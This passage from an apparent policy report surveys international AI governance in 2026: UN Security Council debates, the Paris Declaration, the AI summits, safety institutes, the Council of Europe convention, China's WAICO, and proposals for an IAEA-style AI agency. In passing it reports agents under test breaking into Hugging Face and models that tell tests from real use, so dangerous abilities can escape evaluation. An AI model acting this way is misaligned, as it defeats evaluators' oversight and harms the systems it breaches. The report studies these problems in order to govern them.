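On 22 September, António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI in his last address to the General Assembly's leaders' week as secretary-general. This went further than the Call, which warns about the speed of development but does not ask companies to slow down. The same day, Trump rejected any international scheme to control AI.

The Security Council discussed AI the next day at a meeting convened by France, which held the rotating presidency. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face spoke, including the heads of both companies involved in the breach. Amodei told the Council that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Altman said that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important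 decisions alone.

Their proposals were more modest than their warnings. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Altman asked for common ways to measure capabilities and risks, quick and accurate incident reports, and secure channels for governments and technical experts to share information about new threats. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also suggested building systems that let states verify what frontier models can do.

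Large companies have a commercial reason to want common standards, because one set of rules is cheaper to follow than many, and they can afford compliance more easily than small rivals. But incident reporting would also expose their failures, and OpenAI had just had a very public failure. The companies' interest in rules therefore does not prove that the rules would be bad, though governments should not let the companies write them.

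Bengio went further and called for licensing frontier AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). This could cause trouble for the panel he co-chairs, because its reports are not allowed to prescribe policy, and a government that already distrusts the panel can now point to a co-chair who advocates a specific policy.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, responded to the executives for the United States. He said worries about control did not justify pausing AI or trying to "constrain it with new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be…*). Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the executives were right and that Britain would seek a single set of global standards when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

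The UN would probably have discussed AI in September 2026 even without the summer's events, but those events made the speakers more specific and more alarmed. World leaders come to New York every September, and the Security Council had already debated AI during the same week in 2025. It held its first formal meeting on the subject in July 2023 and another in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025).

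### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November, within seven weeks of the Call, nine governments and nine companies signed a follow-up, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which cites both the Call and the Security Council meeting. Five of the governments had backed the Call: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. The other four were France, Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone. Neither the United States nor China signed, but the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face did.

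The Paris declaration comes closer than the Call to addressing the Hugging Face breach. Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". The signatories also promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a shared public repository of non-sensitive findings. But the declaration is weaker than the Call on institutions. The Call asked UN members to explore creating a new body, while the declaration says only that there is value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

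No court or inspector can enforce the declaration, and it sets no deadlines. It may still influence companies if the governments that signed it turn its promises into national law. Norway, at least, plans to continue the work by making frontier AI safety its main focus when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027 (Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair*, 2026).

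### What the climate panel achieved

Supporters of the UN panel often compare it to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988. Neither panel does its own research. The IPCC's first report appeared in August 1990, and that December the General Assembly opened negotiations on the climate convention, which governments adopted in May 1992. The IPCC's second report, in 1995, found a discernible human influence on the climate, and the Kyoto Protocol followed in 1997. Its fifth, completed in 2014, preceded the 2015 Paris Agreement.

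The reports were only one cause of these treaties, but they made it harder for diplomats to dispute the basic science while arguing over who should pay. The reports had much less effect on what countries did. The United States never ratified Kyoto, which took more than seven years to enter into force, and global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60% higher in 2024 than in 1990. A shared assessment can help governments agree that a problem exists without making them willing to pay to solve it.

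The IPCC's authority comes partly from a slow procedure. Governments help set its questions, comment on drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line, so they find it awkward to disown the result. Oweke puts a full IPCC cycle at six to seven years. At METR's rate of one doubling every 131 days, the time horizon of leading models would double about 18 times in six and a half years, far too many for a meaningful projection. Between yearly reports it would double nearly three times, growing about sevenfold.

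A slow cycle suits climate science better than AI because the main findings of climate science stay true. Carbon dioxide still traps heat as it did in 1990, but a finding that models cannot do a certain task may be wrong by the time governments approve the wording. The AI panel's explanations of why agents disobey instructions should last longer than its lists of what agents can do.

The AI panel doesn't need governments to approve its findings, which makes it faster and more independent but also makes it easier for governments to ignore findings they dislike. Even when governments do approve findings, their support may not last. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave both the IPCC and the climate convention, although earlier American governments had approved the IPCC's summaries. That decision also suggests that his government opposes the AI panel at least as much because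 of the UN as because of AI.

Climate scientists can also measure temperatures and gases for themselves, while much of the best evidence about frontier models belongs to the companies that make them. If governments wanted the AI panel to have something like the IPCC's authority, they could require developers to give it incident records and test results, under rules to protect secrets.

### Legitimacy without power

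The UN has a strong claim to be involved because AI agents can cause harm in countries that have no AI companies and no seat in the talks between the United States and China. The General Assembly is also one of the few places where those countries can ask for access to the technology as well as protection from it. But Assembly resolutions on AI are recommendations, and even a large majority can't compel OpenAI to do anything if the United States objects.

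The Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member. Such a decision needs nine of the Council's 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it by voting against it. Abstaining does not block it. The veto doesn't apply to procedural questions, such as whether to hold a meeting, which helps explain why the Council has found it much easier to discuss AI than to regulate it.

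The table shows what the permanent members wanted in September and whether they signed the two texts. It draws on Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting as well as Borenstein and Peltz.

| Permanent member | Position at the Council on 23 September 2026 | Signed the Call by 22 September | Signed the Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | International cooperation, with equal attention to development and security | No | No |
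| France | Common rules within the UN and a global governance mechanism | No | Yes |
| Russia | Human control, on terms each state sets for itself; talks by consensus among governments | No | No |
| United Kingdom | Safe AI, transparent companies and global standards | No | Yes |
| United States | No pause and no new global governance structure | No | No |

Given these positions, the United States would almost certainly veto a limit on frontier models, and Russia might too. A veto does some political damage, since the General Assembly now debates every one, but Washington has often accepted that damage on other subjects.

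Critics also consider the Council too slow. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argued after the 2025 debate that AI evolves faster than diplomats can reach consensus, and that the Council's permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945. The point about membership is hard to dispute, but the Council's speed depends on the subject. It can move very fast when its permanent members agree. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it required every state to make financing terrorism a crime.

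The Council could therefore make a narrow decision on AI. It already requires all states to stop private groups from acquiring biological weapons. It could also require governments to make AI developers test whether their models help with such weapons and restrict that help, which would be close to Amodei's proposal. The United States has said it wants stronger enforcement of the biological weapons ban, and no permanent member openly defends giving terrorists this kind of help. The resolution would leave enforcement to national governments, so American officials would still inspect American companies.

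Governments without frontier laboratories also have some power. Aguirre wants every country to shut out AI companies that can't meet basic safety requirements. A small country that did this alone would mostly hurt its own users, but the European Union is a market of about 450 million people, and its Commission and several of its largest members signed the Call. They could make independent evaluation a condition of sale without needing American consent. The rule would apply to products sold in Europe and could require companies to provide evidence about how they train and test models elsewhere, but it would not let European inspectors enter a laboratory in California during an experiment.

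## AI summits, the Council of Europe convention and China's proposed organisation

American companies have let British officials test their unreleased models since 2024, an arrangement that grew out of the first AI summit. Governments have also worked outside the UN on a Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights, and China is setting up an AI organisation in Shanghai.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

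Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The declaration signed there warned that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Seoul six months later, ministers agreed to work towards shared thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe. They agreed to do this before the next summit, in Paris, but that summit produced no thresholds.

By the Paris meeting, the focus had moved away from safety. Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI on the eve of the meeting, and the US vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety." The final statement dealt mainly with access, sustainability and jobs. The United States and Britain refused to sign it, and Britain complained that it did not address national security enough.

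India called its meeting in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit and made access for developing countries its main theme. The Indian government counted more than $250 billion in pledges for infrastructure. Leading developers made new voluntary commitments to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to test models better in more languages.

| Summit | Days since the previous one | Backers of the main text | United States | China |
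|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | – | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 202 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | 265 | about 60 countries | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 371 | 88 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes |
| Geneva, June 2027 | 490 | – | – | – |

Diplomatic attention to safety has not simply followed AI capability. Between the Bletchley Park and New Delhi summits, METR's time horizon for leading models grew about eightyfold, doubling every 131 days. Over the same period, the summit texts became milder as more governments signed them, and each gap between summits was longer than the last.

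A change of government in Washington explains part of this shift, and the choice of host explains much of the rest, because the host sets the agenda. France wanted data centres, and India wanted to speak for countries that have few. Rising capability probably still drove the change, since more useful models give governments more reason to want a share of them, but pledges to build data centres are not evidence that governments want rules.

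Demand for safety rules rose sharply again in the summer of 2026, after the breach at Hugging Face. The summits could do little to meet it because the next one was almost a year away, so Finland and Norway organised their appeal separately. Incidents therefore seem to have moved governments more than steady progress in AI capability did.

The Geneva summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027. La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) reports two priorities: AI as a source of innovation and social progress, and its reliable and responsible development. The second brings safety back into the summits' stated aims. The Swiss government has budgeted nearly six million francs and put Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, in charge. Albert Rösti, the minister who announced the dates, also wants governance to be "operational" and developing countries to take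 part, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

### What the companies promised in Seoul

Companies made the most specific promises of the summit series. In Seoul, 16 AI developers, later 20, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, stating which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would measure them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below the thresholds it had set.

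Twelve of the 20 companies had published such a framework by March 2025, according to METR. They included the largest American developers, although xAI had published only a draft and then missed its own deadline for finishing it. In 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost no company had specified the capabilities that would make it pause development, although doing so was the central promise of the commitments.

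Companies also interpreted the commitments for themselves. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its safety documentation until weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped a pledge to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, arguing that a pause by one company would let less careful rivals set the pace. Companies have the same incentive to break their commitments that states have to break a treaty, but nobody can penalise companies that do.

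A summit turned safety frameworks from a loose idea into common practice, and they have had more effect where legislators then made them compulsory. Since January 2026, a Californian law has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

### The institutes and their joint tests

Britain and the United States announced government AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. Ten members, including Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the EU, launched an international network of such institutes in San Francisco in November 2024.

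Most of the names have since changed. In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute and dropped bias and free speech from its remit to concentrate on crime and national security. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June, and the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December. The word "safety" had become a political liability in Washington, but much of the technical work continued. British testers examined the safeguards of Fable 5 before its launch in 2026, and the American centre was among the first to learn of the encryption weaknesses.

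The network's joint tests have mostly been about how to test. In the first, in 2024, several institutes gave Meta's Llama 3.1 the same questions and found that small differences in method could noticeably change the scores. The second covered ten languages and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. The third, in 2025, tested agents. Testers learned that they had to read an agent's record of its steps as well as check the final result, since an agent may fail to commit fraud because it refused, which is reassuring, or only because a tool broke.

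These results are modest, but a treaty limiting what models may do would need this kind of agreement on measurement. If two governments get different scores from the same model, each can in good faith accuse the other of cheating.

The American and British institutes went further together, publishing results in December 2024 from tests they had run on OpenAI's o1 before its release. In the American tests, o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model. Tests like these depend on the company's consent and on trust between two intelligence allies, so they would be hard to extend to the whole network.

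The Bletchley summit also commissioned Yoshua Bengio's International AI Safety Report. Its second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, with contributions from more than 100 experts and the backing of over 30 countries and international organisations. The United States backed the first edition but not the second. The report found it had become more common for models to tell a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. That weakens every institute's test results, including joint ones. Anthropic revealed Mythos Preview two months after the second edition came out, and the report's assessment of AI hacking was soon out of date. Bengio's team had issued two shorter updates in the autumn of 2025 to keep the report current between editions. The newer UN panel also publishes short briefs, and governments may start to wonder why they need both.

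### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, is separate from the European Union. Its legally binding Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe can join. Governments began negotiating it in 2022, but preparatory work had begun in 2019. The main worries then were biased algorithms and surveillance, so the original demand for a convention had little to do with frontier models.

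The Council of Europe convention requires parties to make sure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their lifecycle. Parties must assess risks, consider whether to ban uses incompatible with human rights, and give people harmed by a system a way to complain. Each party must also have an independent body to oversee compliance.

How much of this applies depends on who uses the system. If a police force uses software that wrongly flags members of a minority as suspects, the convention applies in full, even if a private contractor runs the software. If a bank uses similar software to refuse loans, the government only has to "address" the risk. Parties can either apply the convention's obligations to companies or take other appropriate measures (European Commission, 2025). Norway declared that it would apply the obligations, and Ukraine declared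 that it would take other measures (Dutch Treaty Database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The EU will apply the obligations through its AI Act.

The Council of Europe convention does not apply when an intelligence agency uses an AI system, although the agency is still expected to respect international law. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a blanket exemption that covers national security work by any type of entity, so a company working for the agency would be exempt too. The article also criticises the convention's vague duty on private companies, a serious gap because companies develop most AI. The convention also excludes national defence and most research. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested, and the convention covers testing only where it could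 interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Negotiators left these gaps to accommodate states that regulate companies in very different ways, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, relates the treaty's treatment of public and private actors to this negotiating setting. All four countries signed, but none has ratified, so the concessions have achieved little beyond signatures.

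By late October 2026 the convention was not yet in force, with 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. It needs five ratifications, including three from members of the Council of Europe, and then takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month wait, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. None of its 27 countries has signed separately, so the three will probably have to come from Council members outside the EU, such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine or Britain. If four more governments had ratified in December 2026, the convention would have entered into force in April 2027 at the earliest.

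The delay seems to come from ordinary ratification procedure and not, at least in the EU, from opposition to the treaty. The European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records 455 votes in favour of joining, 101 against and 74 abstentions. Governments also have little reason to hurry over a treaty that doesn't deal with the AI incidents in the news.

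### China's organisation in Shanghai

China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025. In an AI plan published three days earlier, the Trump administration had told American officials to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) also lists Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela. Eight more countries signed at the end of July, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania.

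The standing committee of China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026. Three days later the foreign ministry said that China was the first country to ratify and that there were 38 founding members. Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, quotes the ministry's spokesman as saying that China would push to get the organisation running. WAICO has a signed treaty and a headquarters city, but it is still being set up.

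The agreement's stated aim is AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, which links the communications ministries of former Soviet states, lists the new organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. The Chinese foreign ministry stresses practical cooperation and training for developing countries. None of these purposes would limit what a frontier developer may build.

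Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative. He added that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI. Kazakhstan's president thought WAICO could become a leading institution. Xinhua is a state agency and had no reason to look for critics. None of the founders named in these accounts belongs to the G7, and the American instruction to counter Chinese influence strongly suggests that Washington opposes the project.

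For many members, joining WAICO need not mean taking China's side. Georgia has signed both WAICO's agreement and the Council of Europe convention. Indonesia and Brazil came under the new American licensing rule for advanced chips in November, which gives them a reason to want a second supplier. Members mostly want access to AI, and that demand grows as models become more capable. But China also gains customers for its models and votes for its standards, and it would probably want those however capable the models were.

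### What could happen by the end of 2027

The network of institutes is best placed to expand shared testing because it needs no new treaty. Its members could agree on one set of hacking and biology tests and run them on each major model. Companies would have to grant access before release, and the US government would have to let foreign institutes see results it may consider secret. A smaller group that already shares intelligence could start sooner, though China would have no reason to trust that group's findings.

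The Geneva summit would be a good place to agree on sharing AI incident reports. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published a common format for them in 2025, and California already collects reports. Ministers could agree in June to use one format and send each other serious reports within a few days. The agreement would not need ratification and would be useful even if only the countries with large markets took part. It would cover most frontier models only if American companies reported through their own government or other countries made reporting a condition of sale.

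WAICO could begin work on common standards within a year if enough members ratify quickly. Shared technical formats would help poorer countries switch between suppliers. Safety standards are harder, because if WAICO's test differed from the one the institutes use, a developer could choose whichever its model passes. China could reduce that risk by submitting WAICO's methods to the existing international standards bodies, where American and European experts also sit.

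Of these bodies, only the Council of Europe has binding AI duties ready to take effect, and four more ratifications of its convention are possible during 2027. The convention would change little within the EU, where the AI Act already regulates companies. It would matter more in countries such as Moldova or Armenia, which would have to provide oversight and a way to file complaints.

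## Proposals for a new agency modelled on existing ones

No worldwide body can inspect an AI developer or make it meet a safety standard. Since 2023, researchers, company executives and former heads of state have proposed agencies that could. Nearly all the proposals are modelled on an organisation that governments created for another purpose, most often the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

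### Four bodies and seven models

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed four bodies. The group included Yoshua Bengio and employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the science, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help governments apply them and perhaps check compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build AI for countries that lack it, much as the vaccine alliance Gavi negotiates bulk contracts for poorer countries. An AI Safety Project would give safety researchers the computing power and access to models they need.

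Ho and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in each proposal. The commission would have little settled research to assess, and governments could politicise its work. Standards might lag behind the technology. The Collaborative might spread dangerous systems while trying to share useful ones, and the Safety Project could draw safety researchers away from the companies whose models most need their attention. By the end of 2026, only the commission existed in a recognisable form, as the UN scientific panel, although China's new organisation in Shanghai shares the Collaborative's aim of wider access.

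Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed 49 proposals and sorted them into seven models by what the institution would do.

| Function | Usual precedent | A proposal for AI | A criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | Climate panel | Intergovernmental panel on AI | Companies restrict access to data |
| Political consensus and norms | G7, G20, OECD | A forum for non-binding standards | Broad membership produces weak agreements |
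| Coordinating regulation | Aviation and financial-crime bodies | Certifying countries' AI oversight | Standards are slow to change |
| Enforcing restrictions | IAEA | An "IAEA for AI" | States may never accept such close inspection |
| Emergency response | Financial Stability Board | Geotechnology Stability Board | Help may come too late |
| Joint research | CERN | A shared public supercomputer | Models could leak |
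| Sharing benefits | Gavi, the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Frontier AI Collaborative | Could spread dangerous technology |

Proposals to enforce restrictions were especially common. So few proposals covered emergency response that Maas and Villalobos found hardly any published criticism of it. Yet governments asked for this function most clearly after the incidents of 2026, when the United States and China agreed on a warning channel and the Finnish-Norwegian appeal called for shared incident reports. In their earlier review, Maas and Villalobos had pointed to the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents as an overlooked precedent.

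### New calls in 2025 and 2026

Proposals for an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency became popular in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI wanted an authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how widely companies deploy them. The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, asked governments to have the UN's International Law Commission draft a treaty creating an International AI Safety Agency. After the Seoul summit, their then chair, former Irish president Mary Robinson, said The Elders wanted binding, globally agreed rules because voluntary agreements between companies and a few countries were not enough.

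Later proposals vary in how much they would build from scratch. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) would rely on the existing network of AI safety institutes to oversee audits of the largest models, with authority to pause development if the risks were unacceptable. This would greatly expand the role of a network that has so far compared testing methods. In RegulatingAI Podcast's *Why the World Needs an International AI Agency* (2025), Mark Robinson, a science diplomacy adviser at Oxford University, calls for a dedicated agency to be in place before a crisis. Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* calls for an observatory to give early warnings, an international certification system and a UN framework convention, but only a feasibility study on a UN agency.

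In September 2026 several such calls appeared within a week, just before world leaders met in New York. Digital Journal published *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) on the 16th. The next day Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, argued that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now manage AI. Ahmet Üzümcü ran the chemical weapons inspectorate from 2010 to 2018, so he is one of the few advocates who have managed international inspectors. On the 21st The Elders asked the United States and China to take the lead in starting negotiations on common safety standards.

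Robinson and Üzümcü are right that governments have cooperated against such dangers, but the precedents differ in how much power states gave up. The World Health Organization needs a government's consent to send a team, and in January 2021 its experts had to wait for Chinese permission to study how Covid-19 began. Nuclear inspectors have much stronger rights, which is why so many proposals for an AI agency copy them, but governments took half a century to grant those rights.

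### From the Baruch Plan to the inspections after Iraq

In March 1946 an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage uranium mines and the plants that could make bomb material. The committee doubted that inspectors could police such plants if national governments ran them. If only the authority could lawfully run them, any other plant would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

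Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations that June, adding a provision that no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to lose its veto. In December a UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

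Dwight Eisenhower revived the idea of an agency in 1953 in a much weaker form. The IAEA's statute, in force from July 1957, gave it the job of spreading civilian nuclear technology and checking that countries did not use its help to make weapons. Its first safeguards system, introduced in 1961, covered only particular plants and materials. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. In return, those countries kept access to civilian technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers, which accept inspections only voluntarily, promised to pursue disarmament.

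Iraq exposed the main gap. It belonged to the treaty and had passed its inspections, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a complex that IAEA inspectors had visited regularly to check the material Iraq declared. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, which requires states to declare much more, including research and the manufacture of certain equipment. It also lets inspectors visit other locations at short notice and wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material. More than 140 states now apply the protocol, but each had to accept it separately. Iran has never ratified it and stopped applying it in 2021.

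### How nuclear safeguards work

A government declares its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they can count, weigh and sample. They also seal containers and install cameras in storage halls so that they do not have to measure everything again at each visit.

The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors aim to detect a loss sooner if the material needs less work before it can be used in a bomb. They aim for one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

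Accounting alone cannot always meet these goals. If a plant extracts 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from used fuel and can measure it to within 1%, its accounts could be off by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, even if none has been stolen. Inspectors at large plants therefore also rely on cameras, permanent instruments and frequent checks of smaller batches.

The IAEA has about 2,500 staff. Each year in the early 2020s, it carried out about 3,000 field checks and spent around €150 million from its regular budget on safeguards, nearly twice the chemical inspectorate's entire budget for 2026.

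The IAEA's 35-member board can vote to find a state in breach of its safeguards agreement and report it to the Security Council, but the board has no police or sanctions of its own. Inspectors caught North Korea in a false declaration in 1992, but North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In June 2025 the board declared Iran in breach, and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites the following day. In both cases the inspectors did their technical work, and other governments decided how to respond.

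### What an AI inspector would count

Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to fissile material because they are physical objects that few companies can make. But 25 kilograms of uranium-235 will be as dangerous in ten years as it is today, while the computing needed for a dangerous model keeps getting cheaper. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train now would cost $10 million in four years. An AI agency would have to keep lowering the threshold for inspection, and inspect more companies each time.

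The trained model is more dangerous than the chips and much harder to count. A thief who copies it leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show no loss. Someone with enough chips could run the stolen model the same day, so a one-month detection goal would be far too slow. Inspectors would have to find a forbidden model during training, which can take months, or make sure that nobody could steal it afterwards.

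Governments would probably make the declarations, as they do for nuclear material, but companies have the information. To report accurately, a state would need a law requiring its developers to keep records and hand them over. The EU already requires developers to notify the European Commission when a model's training passes a compute threshold, so such a duty is practical where regulators have the staff to use the information.

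An inspector in a data centre would see servers, electricity meters and perhaps a log of the jobs that ran. These could reveal an undeclared training run, but the agency would still have to test the resulting model, which might detect that it was being tested.

The nuclear enforcement system would be the easiest to adapt to AI, but it might help the least. An AI agency's board could report a violation to the Security Council, but the United States and China could each veto any response.

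Stewart, one of the critics whom Maas and Villalobos review, suggests copying a different part of the IAEA, its physical protection missions. Foreign experts visit at a government's invitation to review how well the country guards its nuclear material and regulates the people who handle it. An AI version could examine whether a national regulator is competent and whether laboratories protect their models from theft. A government with something to hide would not invite the experts, but most governments are more likely to be unprepared than cheating, and outside experts could help them.

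### A joint laboratory

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a model for cooperation without policing. Twelve European countries founded it in 1954 because none of them could easily afford the machines that American physicists were building. It now has 25 member states, which contribute roughly in proportion to their national income. Its convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results.

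Designers of a "CERN for AI" disagree about what the laboratory would be for. Philipp Slusallek, a German computer scientist, wanted an open project that shares data and knowledge freely. LAION, a group that builds open AI datasets, called for a public supercomputer with at least 100,000 advanced chips. At $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost $3 billion, about twice CERN's annual budget, and the machine would still be smaller than the largest private ones. Charlotte Stix proposed a small headquarters with most of the research spread across affiliated laboratories. Andrea Miotti's design, called MAGIC, is the most drastic and is close to the monopoly in the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. Developing the most advanced AI would be banned everywhere else in the world, and the facility would release only results it had proved safe.

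CERN is a poor match for a project to build frontier models. Its discoveries have little immediate military or commercial value, so members lose little by publishing them. A joint AI laboratory would produce models that every member wanted for its own use, and publishing them could spread the danger the laboratory was meant to contain. CERN is also slow at building large machines. Its members approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and the collider started up in 2008.

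The model suits safety research better, since one developer's method for detecting deception in a model could make every other developer's models safer. Ho and colleagues would include companies in their AI Safety Project and limit who could see which models. Kaushik and Korda, cited in the Maas and Villalobos review, object that the Manhattan Project had a single goal, whereas researchers disagree about what AI safety means. But a laboratory does not need a single approach. Two rival teams at CERN searched for the Higgs boson with different detectors, and physicists trusted the discovery in 2012 largely because both had found it.

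The bigger difficulty is access to the companies' newest models. A public laboratory would need them to study the newest dangers, but the companies would worry about theft. The laboratory could start with open models, which much safety research already depends on, but these would probably lack some of the most worrying abilities.

### Certifying countries through trade

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and certify countries whose regulators applied them. Each country would supervise its own companies, so international inspectors would not enter American or Chinese laboratories. Certified countries would refuse imports that contain or depend on AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries specialised chips.

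To keep its certificate, a country might also have to write these trade restrictions into its own law. Sanctions are often weak because each government would rather let others bear the cost, but here a government that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk its own certificate. Trager and colleagues would let the organisation monitor companies directly if a country has no regulator and asks it to. Their proposal does not cover AI that states build for their armed forces or intelligence agencies.

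One possible model for an AI agency is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which has 193 members, sets safety standards and has audited national regulators since 1999. ICAO doesn't ground airlines, but governments decide which foreign airlines to admit partly by judging whether the airline's home country meets ICAO's standards. From May 2021 to September 2023, the United States barred Mexican airlines from adding new services there because the American regulator had found Mexico's oversight below those standards. The regulator restored Mexico's safety rating after Mexico changed its aviation law.

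The financial model is faster and more coercive. The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in July 1989 to fight money laundering, and within a year it had published forty recommendations, which no treaty makes binding. FATF members and regional partners review one another, and the organisation publishes lists of countries with serious failings, which banks then treat as riskier. It named 23 jurisdictions as uncooperative between 2000 and 2001, and had removed them all by October 2006 after they changed their laws. IMF economists estimated in 2021 that being put on the later "grey list" reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. The FATF exerts this strong pressure without inspectors or courts, but money laundering remains widespread, and a country can pass the recommended laws without enforcing them well.

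AI would be harder to exclude than an aircraft or a bank. An airliner has a registration number and lands at an airport, but a customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a pump. The import ban would work best against AI services sold online and could do little about models people had already downloaded. ICAO also takes about two years on average to adopt a new standard. An AI organisation that worked at this pace would do better to regulate how governments supervise companies than to set limits on particular abilities.

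The scheme also depends on who joins first. A group that excluded the United States would have to refuse goods made with American AI, which now make up a large share of its members' imports. FATF could put pressure on small financial centres because its founders controlled the largest banking markets. An AI organisation that included both the United States and China would have similar power over the rest of the world. Without them, the EU could still set conditions for selling in its own market, but cutting off trade would hurt its members at least as much as it hurt the United States.

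### A bargain that starts with the superpowers

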